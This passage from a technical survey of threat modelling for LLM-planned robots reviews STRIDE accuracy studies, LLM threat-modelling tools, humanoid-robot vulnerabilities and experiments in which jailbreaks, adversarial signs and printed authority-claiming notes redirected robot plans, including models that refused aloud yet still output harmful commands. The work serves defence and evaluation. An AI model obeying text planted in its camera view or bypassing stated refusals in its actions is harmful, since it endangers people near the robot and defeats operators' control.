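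An attacker's aim may be to stop the robot. Liu and colleagues describe attacks that repeatedly trigger an LLM-controlled robot's safety responses until it can't do its job. A strict safety check makes such attacks easier, and operators who get tired of false stops may loosen it or switch it off.

A late check also does not remove the cause. If a sign's words have got into D1, the check may block the resulting command while P4 keeps adding those words to new prompts. The robot then stops at the same doorway on every job until someone traces the problem to the memory and deletes the entry.

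## How many threats do analysts and software tools find, and how many do they miss?

A team can rank and defend against only the threats on its list. An overlooked threat gets no defence unless a control meant for something else happens to stop it. Researchers measure the quality of such lists with two figures. Precision is the share of reported threats that are valid, and recall is the share of valid threats that someone reported:

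$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

*TP* is the number of valid threats on the list, *FP* is the number of invalid ones, and *FN* is the number of valid threats missing from it. If a team reports 20 threats, 16 of them valid, and the system has 40 valid threats in all, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.4.

A judge can work out precision by checking only the threats on the team's list. Recall is harder to measure because the judge also has to know which threats the team missed, and nobody has a complete list of the threats to a real system. Researchers therefore write a reference list, and the recall they report depends on what they put in it.

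### What 57 students found with STRIDE

When Scandariato and colleagues set out to measure how well STRIDE worked, they knew of no published figures. Over three years, 57 master's students in a software design course applied STRIDE element by element to a digital publishing system used by journalists, advertisers and news subscribers.

The students worked in teams of three to five. They had three lectures and a four-hour practical session, then about ten days to finish at home. In the first two years, the system had no logins, logs or encryption. In the third year, the teams first added login and access controls, then analysed a much larger diagram.

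| | First two years | Third year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 41, in 10 teams | 16, in 4 teams |
| Average size of diagram | 14.3 elements | 47.25 elements |
| Average working time per team | 25.1 hours | 73.75 hours |
| Valid threats per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The rate of 1.8 an hour is the best case. It leaves out the time the teams spent writing up their threats, and including that time halves the rate to 0.9.

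About four in five of the reported threats were valid, but the teams missed nearly two thirds of the threats on the reference list. Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 of the 55 threats that applied to its part of the system, while another found 8 of 60. Half the teams in the first two years found a quarter or less. The best team had the smallest diagram, with seven elements, and reported the most invalid threats (15).

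Teams that spent longer on the search didn't find more threats, but those that rated it as harder did. Scandariato and colleagues suggest that these teams had a better idea of how difficult the task was. Most students considered it moderately difficult and didn't seem to realise how much they had missed, so a team's confidence is a poor sign that its list of threats is complete.

The teams overlooked denial of service most often, missing almost three such threats for each one they found. Their precision was lowest for repudiation, where about half their entries were wrong, often because the description was too vague to describe a real attack. Scandariato and colleagues looked for particular threats that every team had missed, but found none. They had the impression that the number of possibilities had overwhelmed the students.

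Precision and recall in the third year were close to the earlier figures, which suggests that the results don't depend on the system having no security controls. But only four teams took part that year, and one expert instead of two marked their work. The fall in threats per hour was not statistically significant.

The exercise also seems to have improved the third-year teams' security requirements, which these figures don't measure. Before the STRIDE analysis, the researchers asked the teams to write requirements for logins and access rights. All four skipped the logins and assumed that users could identify themselves somehow. Afterwards, the teams asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that time out and protection against fake versions of the site. There was no comparison group, so a second look at the system without STRIDE might have had a similar effect.

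### How the reference list affects recall

Two of the researchers made the reference list. They started with the 12 threat trees in the book that describes STRIDE and decided which of the threats at the ends of the branches applied to the publishing system, which left about 60. Working separately, the two researchers then marked the 260 threats that the first ten teams had reported, and disagreed on fewer than 4% of them.

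This level of agreement shows that the two markers used the trees consistently, but it doesn't show that the trees were complete. To count as valid, a threat had to match one in the trees, apply to the system and be realistic. A real threat missing from the trees could not raise a team's recall, and the markers might even have counted it as an error. The students also had the same trees in front of them, so the recall of 0.36 measures only how much of a known checklist they covered.

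The markers also counted each kind of threat only once, so a team that described eavesdropping on one data flow didn't have to repeat it for every other flow. This was fair because the teams had permission to work that way. But a full list of every threat at every element would have averaged 214 entries, and the same 21 valid threats per team would give a recall of about 0.1 against that list.

The full list had about 15 threats per element. At that ratio, the ground robot's 40 elements would have about 600 threats, and one analyst who found 1.8 an hour would need more than 40 working days to find them all.

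A team's assumptions change the list too. One team in the study assumed that the system could never run out of storage, which ruled out some denial-of-service threats. Another assumed that other systems shared the same storage, which added ways for information to leak. The markers accepted both assumptions and adjusted the list for each team.

Such assumptions are common. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined 640 assumptions from 96 threat models of the same online business application, about 6.7 per model. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) reports that most of them either justified a threat or ruled one out, and that 78% concerned security. The rest included statements about what a component does.

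Two teams with the same diagram can therefore list different numbers of valid threats without either being wrong. In the ground robot example, a team that trusts the outside service (E4) would leave out the poisoned reply. If that assumption isn't written down, a reviewer can't tell whether the team excluded the threat on purpose or overlooked it.

### Does it matter which STRIDE procedure people use?

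Mbaka and Tuma repeated an earlier experiment that compared the two ways of applying STRIDE. They gave 45 master's students, in 21 pairs and one group of three, about two hours to analyse a home monitoring system with sensors and actuators. Twelve groups examined one element at a time and ten examined interactions. The original experiment had 110 students in larger teams and allowed about four hours.

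| | Replication, per element | Replication, per interaction | Original, per element | Original, per interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid threats per group | 5.33 | 5.90 | 14.3 | 11.6 |
| Valid threats per hour | 2.5 | 3.57 | 4.35 | 3.27 |
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Neither experiment found a significant difference in speed or precision, and the small differences in the original and the replication were in opposite directions. Much of the gap in the replication's hourly rates comes from one group, which found ten valid threats in 55 minutes but reported 30 invalid ones. Without that group, the average hourly rate for interactions would fall from 3.57 to about 2.8.

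Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the two procedures were equivalent, which they defined as within half a threat an hour and five percentage points of precision. The results established neither equivalence nor a difference, so they do not support Mbaka and Tuma's conclusion that the procedures are not equivalent. With only 22 groups and such varied scores, the study could have missed a moderate advantage for either procedure.

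Recall matters most for a team worried about missed threats. The original experiment found a significant difference in recall, but the replication didn't measure recall, so these two studies don't show whether that result could be replicated.

The low precision in the replication partly reflects strict marking. A threat without a description or a stated assumption counted as invalid, even if the student had chosen the right element and category. One group submitted 70 entries, of which 63 were invalid. The publishing study used different marking rules, so its precision of 0.81 doesn't show that its students were twice as accurate.

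It is also uncertain how well student results apply to professionals. Tuma and Mbaka report that experts tend to cover the STRIDE categories more evenly, while beginners concentrate on tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Mbaka and Tuma report that studies of experts have found very high accuracy. But accuracy is judged only on the threats people report, so a very accurate expert may still miss many others.

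### Can a diagram or an LLM help people reject false threats?

Once a team has a list of possible threats, someone has to decide which are real. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) describes a planned experiment on what helps people do this. It is a registered report, which sets out the method before the main data collection. The main experiment was to involve practitioners, but the figures below come from a pilot with 41 master's students.

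Each student read about two routine tasks: updating a code repository on GitHub and deploying software on Kubernetes, which runs software across many computers. Each task came with five real threats and five false ones. In one false threat, an outsider without privileges submits code to a repository, which GitHub's protection rules can prevent.

Some students also received a data-flow diagram, advice from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, or both. The last column of the table is calculated from the group averages.

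| Extra material | Real threats accepted, out of 10 | False threats accepted, out of 10 | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagram and LLM | 8.1 | 7.4 | 0.52 |
| LLM only | 9.4 | 4.7 | 0.67 |
| Diagram only | 6.0 | 3.5 | 0.63 |
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 | 0.70 |

Students with the LLM accepted more real threats and more false ones. Those with both the LLM and the diagram accepted about three quarters of the false threats. The group with no extra material had the highest precision and still recognised most of the real threats.

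All the students with access to the LLM accepted its first answer, and most of them knew little about security. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so a better model might mislead people less often. But accepting the first answer could still be a problem, especially if that answer is more convincing.

The diagram didn't help either. Students who had it recognised about seven of the ten real threats on average, while those without it recognised more than eight. Mbaka and Tuma describe this as no major difference, although their test gave a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Each group had only about ten students, so the result could easily change in a larger study. The result also has little bearing on whether diagrams help people find threats, because these students received threats that somebody else had already written out and located.

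### How software produces a list of threats

With a rule-based tool, the analyst draws the diagram and the software adds ready-made threats based on each element's type and the boundaries each flow crosses. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) gives OWASP Threat Dragon as an example.

For the ground robot, such a tool might add the three STRIDE threats for data flows to both DF7 and DF13, because both cross a trust boundary. It won't list the threat that a sign in the video could change the plan unless its library has a rule about text in images.

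These tools are predictable, but they can produce long lists of threats. Scandariato and colleagues describe an early Microsoft prototype whose user had to prune a very long list using the team's assumptions.

LLM-based tools write new threats for the system in question. Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025), in *ThreMoLIA*, describe the design of one such tool, intended for software that contains LLMs. It works in four steps:

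1. The tool collects design documents, diagrams, threat catalogues and earlier threat models.
2. It converts them into vectors, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and retrieves those closest to the request.
3. It combines the retrieved material, the user's request and standing instructions into a prompt, and an LLM writes the threat model.
4. It checks the format and quality of the result and gives it a score, so that the user can decide whether to revise the request.

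This method can connect a threat to details that a fixed rule would ignore, such as a document explaining that P5 copies text from images. But the tool may fail to retrieve that document. Jedrzejewski and colleagues also warn that important details may get lost or cut off if the prompt contains too much material. Because an LLM can give different answers to the same request, one run may miss a threat that another finds.

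### Testing tools on applications with known flaws

ThreMoLIA's three designers and two colleagues from Ericsson later tested it without using an expert's reference list. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used two applications deliberately built with security flaws for training. The test included 7 known flaws in AzureGoat, a cloud application, and 63 in VulnBank, a banking application, with 10 of the 63 in VulnBank's AI customer support.

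The researchers gave both tools, ThreMoLIA (running on OpenAI's GPT-5) and the Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool, a description and diagrams of each application, but not the list of flaws. An expert then counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable. The researchers also tested ThreMoLIA on VulnBank with different amounts of project documentation.

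| Tool and input | AzureGoat | VulnBank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 | 35 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, no extra documentation | 7 of 7 | 46 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, some documentation | | 54 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, more documentation | | 52 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, last two combined | | 58 of 63 |

Counting its best result for each application, ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 flaws (93%), while Microsoft's tool covered 39 (56%). Without extra documentation, which makes the comparison fairer, ThreMoLIA covered 53 (76%).

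Microsoft's tool missed all ten AI flaws, while ThreMoLIA's best configurations found them all. This fits what Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found, that a STRIDE-based list missed prompt injection. The best ThreMoLIA result covered 26 more flaws than Microsoft's tool, but AI flaws account for only 10 of that difference. Of the 60 non-AI flaws, ThreMoLIA covered 55 and Microsoft's tool covered 39.

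Adamov and colleagues built the winning tool, and they didn't count false positives. They argue that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw, and that the number of valid threats has no upper limit. However, a tool could cover nearly every flaw by producing thousands of threats, too many for anyone to read. ThreMoLIA also uses an LLM to remove invented threats, but the study doesn't measure how well this works. The results therefore show the tool's coverage, but not how many threats an engineer would have to read and reject.

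Another possible problem is that GPT-5 learned about the applications' flaws during training, since both applications are public. The researchers changed the names to reduce this risk, but a model might still recognise an application from its structure.

The known flaws are still a useful reference because they definitely exist, so a tool can't lose marks merely because its results differ from an expert's opinion. However, an expert has to decide whether a general threat matches a specific flaw, and the list contains only flaws that the makers added deliberately or knew about.

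### Comparing tools with human analysts

Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable result in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*. They collected 56 threat models that six LLM-based tools had produced for two systems involving biometric authentication, such as face or fingerprint recognition. They compared these with four reference lists representing the work of both beginners and experts.

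The tools' threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools scored low and were especially poor at finding the threats that experts had identified. How a tool prompted its model mattered about as much as the model's reasoning ability, so a team that buys a tool for its strong model may be disappointed if the prompts are weak.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Adamov and colleagues, because the two studies used different reference lists. A known flaw in a training application may be a textbook mistake, while an expert's list can include threats that depend on how an unusual system works, and the ground robot has many of these.

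The benchmark used another model to match the threats automatically by meaning. Grofsky (2025) also used automatic matching to evaluate AegisShield, an LLM-based tool. He compared more than 8,000 generated threats with 243 expert-identified threats from 15 case studies, and found that the two sets were similar in meaning.

Automatic matching makes large tests possible, but it can miss important differences between threats with similar wording. For example, "an attacker forges a stop command" and "an attacker blocks a stop command" differ by only one word, but the first attack halts the robot and the second may let it run into someone.

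Other studies judge the quality of a tool's output without checking what it misses. Leo and colleagues at Amazon Web Services built ThreatForest, which reads an application's source code, proposes threats, draws an attack tree for each and suggests defences. Simple programs check, for example, that every threat refers to a component that exists, and people can correct the results at three points.

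Leo and colleagues tested ThreatForest on seven applications, and it produced an average of 12 threats for each. A panel of LLM raters scored its threats, attack trees and defences between 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1. Because LLM judges tend to be lenient, the researchers added a second check that could only lower the scores. The scores don't measure recall, so ThreatForest could miss the most important threat even if all the threats it lists are good.

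ThreatForest was weakest at assigning catalogue codes. It uses a text-similarity model to match each attack step to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK or a similar catalogue, and the raters considered only 29% of the matches defensible. When an LLM did the whole job in one request, the share was 63%. Grofsky reports a success rate of 85.4% for AegisShield in mapping threats to ATT&CK, but this seems to count whether the tool assigned any technique at all, which is an easier test. A team that lets software assign the codes would still have to check them.

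### Can small models apply the STRIDE categories?

A company that doesn't want to send its robot's design to an outside provider could run a small language model on its own computers. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight such models in 52 configurations. The models received descriptions of six threats to 5G mobile networks and had to choose the STRIDE categories that applied to each, so the test didn't measure whether they could find threats themselves.

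All eight models belong to Meta's Llama family or build on it, and have between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Four are general models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, and the 3B and 1B versions of Llama 3.2. Three are Tele-it models with extra training on telecommunications, and one is Foundation-Sec-8B, which Cisco trained further on security texts. Much stronger models exist, so the scores don't show what LLMs in general can do.

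The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall, and reduced the score for unusable answers:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} \qquad \text{penalised } F_1 = F_1 \times (1 - \text{share of unusable answers})$$

The best configuration, the general Llama 3.1 8B model with a few worked examples in the prompt, scored 68.75%. It chose 11 of the 14 correct labels and 7 incorrect ones. Extra training on security or telecommunications didn't consistently help. Larger models usually did better, and examples helped most of them.

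The six threats and six categories make 36 possible labels, of which 14 are correct. Someone who ticked all 36 would find every correct label but also choose 22 incorrect ones, for an F1 of 56%. Only 8 of the 52 configurations scored higher.

Some answers were unusable because they used a made-up category, contradicted the model's own explanation or were blank. None of the models ever indicated uncertainty. The test had only six threats, so one or two different answers could change the ranking of the best models, but the results give little reason to let models of this size classify threats without supervision.

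### What carries over to robots

None of these results comes from a robot that plans with an LLM. The closest systems are the home monitor with its actuators, a manufacturing application in the ThreatForest test and a drone service among Grofsky's case studies. Students in Liebl and colleagues' notation experiment analysed a companion robot, but the study counted the relevant attack scenarios and did not measure what share of the valid threats the students found.

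The studies suggest that people can miss many threats even with a checklist. There is no obvious reason why robots would be easier to analyse. The ground robot has more elements than the diagrams in the first two years of the publishing study, and its analysts have to consider cameras, radio links and an LLM as well as ordinary software. The exact recall figures don't apply to robots, because a robot would need its own reference list.

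The team's recall would depend heavily on who wrote that list. Suppose researchers used the 38 threats that Nagaraja and colleagues describe in detail for crossings (i), (ii) and (v). A team that found 30 of them would have a recall of 79%. If a robotics engineer then added 22 valid threats that the team had missed, such as someone pushing the robot off course or hostile text remaining in D1, the team's recall would fall to 50% even though its work had not changed.

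Recall also gives every threat equal weight. A team could find 37 of the 38 threats and miss the one that leads to a collision. For a robot, it would make sense to report recall separately for threats that can injure someone. The risk-first experiment at Volvo similarly counted high-priority threats separately, which revealed a difference that the total would have hidden.

Combining several lists is probably the simplest way to miss fewer threats. The two ThreMoLIA runs on VulnBank covered 54 and 52 flaws, and together they covered 58, so each had found some that the other missed. The students in the publishing study also had no common blind spot that the researchers could identify. If three teams each found 36% of the threats independently, their combined recall would be

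$$1 - (1 - 0.36)^3 \approx 0.74$$

Real teams would gain less than this, because some threats are harder for everyone to find. Combining lists also combines their invalid threats, so checking takes longer. If all the teams use the same catalogue, they may all miss a threat it leaves out. It would therefore help to involve people with different knowledge, such as a security analyst, a robotics engineer and someone who works near the machine.

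The method that Adamov and colleagues used could also work for robots. Researchers could write a robot design with known weaknesses, give it to analysts and software tools, and count the weaknesses they find and the invalid threats they report. Unlike the weaknesses in a banking application, some of these would need to have physical effects, such as a vehicle continuing to drive after it loses its wireless link.

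## How is a threat model checked against a working robot?

To check a finished threat model, the team has to examine the robot itself and find out whether the diagram includes everything the robot connects to and whether an attacker could carry out the listed threats. A training application with known flaws can test an analyst or a tool, but it can't show whether the model is right about a particular robot.

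### Taking a humanoid apart

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) examines a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid made in China. Mayoral-Vilches took the robot apart, copied its file system, analysed its programs and the encryption that protects its settings, and watched its network connections while it ran.

*Cybersecurity AI*, a shorter paper by Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), reports that the G1 connected to two outside servers within five seconds of starting and reconnected within seconds if the link dropped. The robot then sent a status report every 300 seconds without telling the operator.

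The connections were encrypted, so an owner watching the network could have seen where the data went but not what it contained. The researchers therefore recorded the data on the robot itself, just before encryption. They recorded for ten minutes on 9 September 2025, long enough for two or three reports. Each report was about 4.5 kilobytes and contained battery readings, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, a list of active services, and the load on the computer.

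It is less clear whether sound and video also left the robot. The G1 had software for streaming both, but the shorter paper says its limited inspection couldn't confirm that they were sent. The summary of the full report, however, lists audio and visual data as transmitted. The traffic figures don't resolve the question. The shorter paper gives a rate of about 1 megabit a second to one server, but a 4.6-kilobyte report every five minutes averages only about 120 bits a second. Either the higher rate describes short bursts, or most of the traffic was something the researchers didn't decode.

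An owner's data-flow diagram would probably omit the G1's report to outside servers every five minutes. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from CIIRC at the Czech Technical University, notes that the robot's public documentation does show a reliance on network communication and remote management. A careful reader would therefore expect some connections, but not necessarily this one.

Several findings, including the telemetry, would change a data-flow diagram. The table shows what each would mean for the ground robot if it had the same feature.

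| Found on the G1 | Change to the ground robot's diagram |
| --- | --- |
| Regular reports to outside servers | A new external entity, and a flow to it from P6 that makes a seventh crossing |
| A chat service that connects to another server without verifying its identity | Another outside flow, open to spoofing |
| Unencrypted sound, video and lidar data on the local network | Internal flows of P6 that an outsider on that network can read |
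| A Bluetooth set-up feature that lets someone nearby take full control | A new way into P6 |
| Exposed debug connectors | Ports to add to the inventory of P6 |

Mayoral-Vilches argues that abstract modelling could not have anticipated such flaws. That is true of the telemetry, because analysts can't apply a checklist to a flow that nobody has drawn, but it is less convincing for the Bluetooth set-up feature. That feature relied on a key that every unit shared, and an analyst who had drawn the connection would have had to ask how the robot verifies who is at the other end.

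Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, a robot security company, and both papers recommend defences based on the kind of AI security software the company develops. The shorter paper also credits the G1 with having no hard-coded secrets, which contradicts the paper's description of the shared keys. The captured reports are stronger evidence than the papers' broader claims about espionage.

### What Unitree has said and fixed

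Unitree disputes the account of the telemetry and says it doesn't collect private or sensitive data without authorisation, according to Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*. The captured reports don't refute this, because battery and joint readings may not count as private. They also don't show that any operator agreed to send the readings.

On 29 September 2025, Unitree said it had finished most of the fixes for recently reported vulnerabilities and would release them soon. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* quotes the statement and includes a complaint from Mayoral-Vilches that the company had ignored earlier reports. A year later, Humanoid Guide relayed a report that independent researchers still hadn't documented a public patch for the Bluetooth flaw.

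In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme published two more ways to take full control of the computer that runs the G1 EDU's motors. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that he reproduced the flaws on four robots. One attack starts over Bluetooth and needs a key, which he could get from Unitree's cloud because the service didn't check who owned the robot. Unitree closed that gap in July and prepared patches for most of the other problems, but The Hacker News found no confirmed firmware release that contained those patches (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

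Flaws like these undermine Nagaraja and colleagues' assumption, in the ground robot's threat model, that no attacker can run privileged code at the start. On the G1 EDU, someone within Bluetooth range could gain that ability. With full control of P6, that person could bypass any check that didn't run on separate hardware.

Laflamme also got one compromised G1 to attack another automatically. He tested this on just two robots in one room, so the test is weak evidence of how far such an attack would spread. Still, it gives a company with several robots a reason to add robot-to-robot threats to its threat model.

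### How four-legged robots differ

Not every robot has the G1's problems. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) compared six commercial platforms and found large differences between makers. Boston Dynamics' Spot uses separate cryptographic keys for each robot, while some Unitree models share credentials across a fleet, so an attacker who extracts the secret from one robot can use it against the others.

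Sabouri also describes a Unitree cloud service, disclosed in 2025, that kept robots connected to the company's servers and could have served as a back door. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that, after the disclosure, Unitree said the vulnerability did not affect newer models, including its humanoids. The later findings on the G1 involve different weaknesses, so they don't disprove this statement.

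The comparison relies on public documents and known vulnerabilities, so a maker's robots can look safer than they are if the maker publishes little or few people have examined them. Sabouri grades the survey's sources by how directly they apply. Fifteen contain tests on four-legged robots, 74 come from neighbouring fields such as drones and cars, and 42 are vendor documents, vulnerability notices and similar material.

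The effect of a threat depends on the robot's body as well as its software. A delay of 50 milliseconds may go unnoticed on a wheeled vehicle, but Sabouri explains that it can make a four-legged robot miss a step on the stairs and fall. A 50 kg robot moving at 3 m/s has 225 joules of kinetic energy, about as much as a 15 kg weight dropped from 1.5 metres. A team that moved the ground robot's planner onto a legged robot could keep much of the diagram but would have to reassess every threat that delays a command on DF7.

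A team could check its own data-flow diagram by recording the robot's network and radio connections during start-up, a normal job, an update and a loss of signal. The team would then need to explain any connection missing from the diagram and any flow in the diagram that never appears in the recording. A ten-minute recording is enough to catch a report sent every five minutes but could easily miss a monthly update.

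### Jailbreaks that reached real robots

The earliest experiments on the predicted threats tested hostile requests from users. BadRobot (2024) was among the first systematic studies of jailbreaks on robots controlled by language models. Huang and colleagues describe three weaknesses it investigated: a fictional setting could make a harmful request seem acceptable, a user could disguise a harmful goal, and a model could refuse in words while still producing the commands for the action.

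RoboPAIR automated the search for hostile requests worded to make a robot act. Its designers tested it with different levels of access to the target system. Both projects used real robots as well as simulations, and both got robots to take harmful actions.

These experiments support the ground robot's first attack chain, in which a user's request enters at crossing (i). They show that hostile words can lead to movement, but not that they would in this design, with its particular model, skills and controls.

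### CHAI: signs for drones and vehicles

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that puts hostile words on a sign in front of a vehicle's camera. The attacker can't tamper with the vehicle or its software, but knows its task and standing instructions and can query the same model beforehand. A language model proposes phrases for the sign and uses the target model's responses to improve its proposals. A search program then looks for the combination of phrase and colours that works on the most images.

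The experiments tested the signs on three tasks: choosing a roof for a drone's emergency landing, deciding how a car should drive, and finding a particular vehicle from the air. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted on images not used in the search.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
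| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Finding a vehicle | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

The columns without a sign matter because a model can make a dangerous choice even when nobody is attacking it. InternVL, a smaller model with downloadable weights, gave the answer the attacker wanted on a third of the driving images without a sign. Adding the sign raised that to about half, a much smaller effect than on GPT-4o.

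Burbano and colleagues then printed signs to test a small robotic vehicle. Another robot blocked its path, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in about 4% of cases without a sign, in 88% with a sign on the other robot, and in 93% with a sign to the side. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17% without a sign to 54% with one on the other robot and 42% with one to the side. GPT-4o's output sometimes included both a warning that the vehicle could collide and the command to proceed.

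The real vehicle took the photographs, but the test scored the model's commands, not collisions. Only the drone simulator test ran a complete control loop. The simulated drone always landed on the safe roof when no sign was present, but adding a sign diverted it to the hazardous roof in 92% of runs.

### Notes on a sorting table

*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary printed notes without optimising their appearance. The task was to put plastic fruit in the correct one of three coloured baskets. Each model received an overhead photograph and a command, and returned an item, a basket and a list of steps.

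The researchers wrote 20 attack texts of four kinds: generic labels, replacement sorting rules, messages that claimed authority, and direct contradictions of the command. They photographed each text, along with a harmless note for comparison, in three layouts of the table and paired each photograph with three versions of the operator's command. They ran each pairing ten times on each of three models, for a total of 5,670 trials.

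Gemini 2.5 Flash did what the attacker wanted in 29.4% of the attack trials and GPT-4o in 27.0%, but Qwen3-VL-32B did so in 5.0%. Neither the harmless note nor generic labels ever produced the attacker's result. Messages that claimed authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command.

A more detailed command could make the robot more vulnerable. Notes containing a replacement rule never worked when the operator only named a basket, but when the operator spelled out the sorting rule, the notes worked in 38% of trials on Gemini and 20% on GPT-4o, apparently because they now had a rule to replace. A team that tests only one phrasing of a command could miss this.

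In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models had read the notes and deferred to them. They also argue that Qwen was safer only because it paid less attention to text, and say that it complied whenever it mentioned a note. Their figures contradict this. Qwen explicitly rejected the note in 20.2% of the failed attacks on it, or about 345 trials, and complied in 90, so it complied in about a fifth of the trials where it mentioned the note. The same calculation gives nearly three fifths for Gemini and over three quarters for GPT-4o.

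Qwen mentioned the notes less often than the other two, so inattention may explain part of its score. But a short explanation needn't list everything that influenced a model, and the researchers used keywords to detect mentions.

They also tried three mitigations. The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded.

| Mitigation | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
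| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second call to the same model to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Software that covers text in the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The instruction cut successful attacks by 75% to 100%, the second call cut them by 85% to 100%, and covering the text stopped them all. Even with the instruction to ignore the notes, GPT-4o followed two of them every time under one version of the command. Most of the attacks that got past the second call used claims of authority or appeals to safety, so the checker tended to miss the kind of note that had worked best on the planner.

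Covering the text worked because the planner never received it, but it would also hide a shelf label or a genuine warning. None of the tasks required reading, so the study couldn't measure this drawback. The same problem appeared in the trust boundary confusion experiment, where models that ignored hostile signs often ignored helpful ones too.

### Which attack chains have evidence?

The table matches the experiments to the nearest part of the ground robot's threat model.

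| Experiment | Nearest crossing | Attack chain | What the test measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadRobot and RoboPAIR | (i) | Direct injection by a user | Actions of simulated and real robots |
| CHAI, drone landing | (vi) | Hostile content seen by a camera | Landings in a simulator |
| CHAI, small vehicle | (vi) | Hostile content seen by a camera | Commands based on photographs |
| Notes on a sorting table | (iii) | Hostile content seen by a camera | Plans based on photographs |
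| No robot experiment found | (iv) | Poisoned reply to the LLM's own query | None |

The two studies match the camera chain only approximately. CHAI's cameras are on the vehicles, which corresponds to crossing (vi), while the sorting study's fixed camera is closer to E3. In both studies, the planning model received the image itself, whereas on the ground robot P5 first turns the image into a description. Neither study tested that step, which could drop the hostile words or pass them on without the visual context that might have made them look suspicious.

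Readers can easily overestimate how much hardware testing exists. Liu and colleagues list the sorting study under "real robot" in their table of 58 attack records, but the arm never moved. The trials used a real workspace and real notes and ended with a written plan.

The poisoned reply has the weakest support. Nagaraja and colleagues base it on a 2023 demonstration with ordinary LLM applications. None of the 58 records, which run to 15 August 2026, describes an attack through a lookup that the model's provider makes during planning. The closest record describes altered messages between a robotic system and an LLM service, which is a threat at crossing (ii).

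A team could test the missing route safely by having an outside service that it controls return a harmless false fact, such as the closure of an open aisle. If E5 looked this up and changed its planned path, this would show that outside content could influence the plan without P3 recording the lookup. The team could then repeat the test with the robot connected. The tests would confirm that the route exists, but an instruction to drop a safety rule is harder to plant than a false fact, so the team would have to test that separately.

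### Why agreement is not physical success

A chatbot jailbreak succeeds once the model writes the forbidden text, but on a robot that text must also become a valid series of commands. Huang and colleagues explain that older jailbreak methods often fail at this stage because the plan contains logical errors or calls functions that the robot doesn't have. BadRobot also reports the opposite problem, in which models refused aloud but still produced the harmful commands. A test that checks only the model's reply can therefore count a failed attack as a success or miss a successful one.

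Liu and colleagues divide an attack into four stages: the model accepts the harmful aim, the plan changes, the system produces executable actions, and the physical result follows. They recommend measuring success at each stage, and in particular reporting the plan and the physical result separately. Over *N* tests, the attack success rates (ASR) are

$$\text{P-ASR} = \frac{N_{\text{plan}}}{N} \qquad \text{E-ASR} = \frac{N_{\text{final}}}{N}$$

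Here $N_{\text{plan}}$ is the number of tests in which the plan meets the attacker's goal, and $N_{\text{final}}$ is the number in which the final state of the surroundings meets it.

Suppose hostile requests produce a plan to enter a restricted area in 60 of 100 tests, and the robot enters the area in 24 of them. P-ASR is 60% and E-ASR is 24%, so the robot carried out 40% of the hostile plans. The team would then look for what stopped the other 36. It can rely more on a limit in P6 that refused the commands than on a pallet that happened to be in the way.

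Checking only the final state can also miss harm, because a robot can hit a worker on its way to the right bay and still finish where it should. A team should therefore define the attacker's goal to include collisions and near misses along the way, and log the whole run.

By these measures, the sorting study measures success at the planning stage, and CHAI's vehicle test measures it at the command stage. Only CHAI's simulated drone landings come close to measuring E-ASR. Dividing the 92% from those landings by the 71% from the still images would be meaningless because the two tests used different scenes.

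Liu and colleagues also want attack tests to report:

- how well the robot does its job without an attack
- how noticeable the attack is
- whether it works on other models, robots and scenes
- whether it lasts through memory updates or further training
- whether it survives changes in distance, angle and light
- how much access and effort it takes

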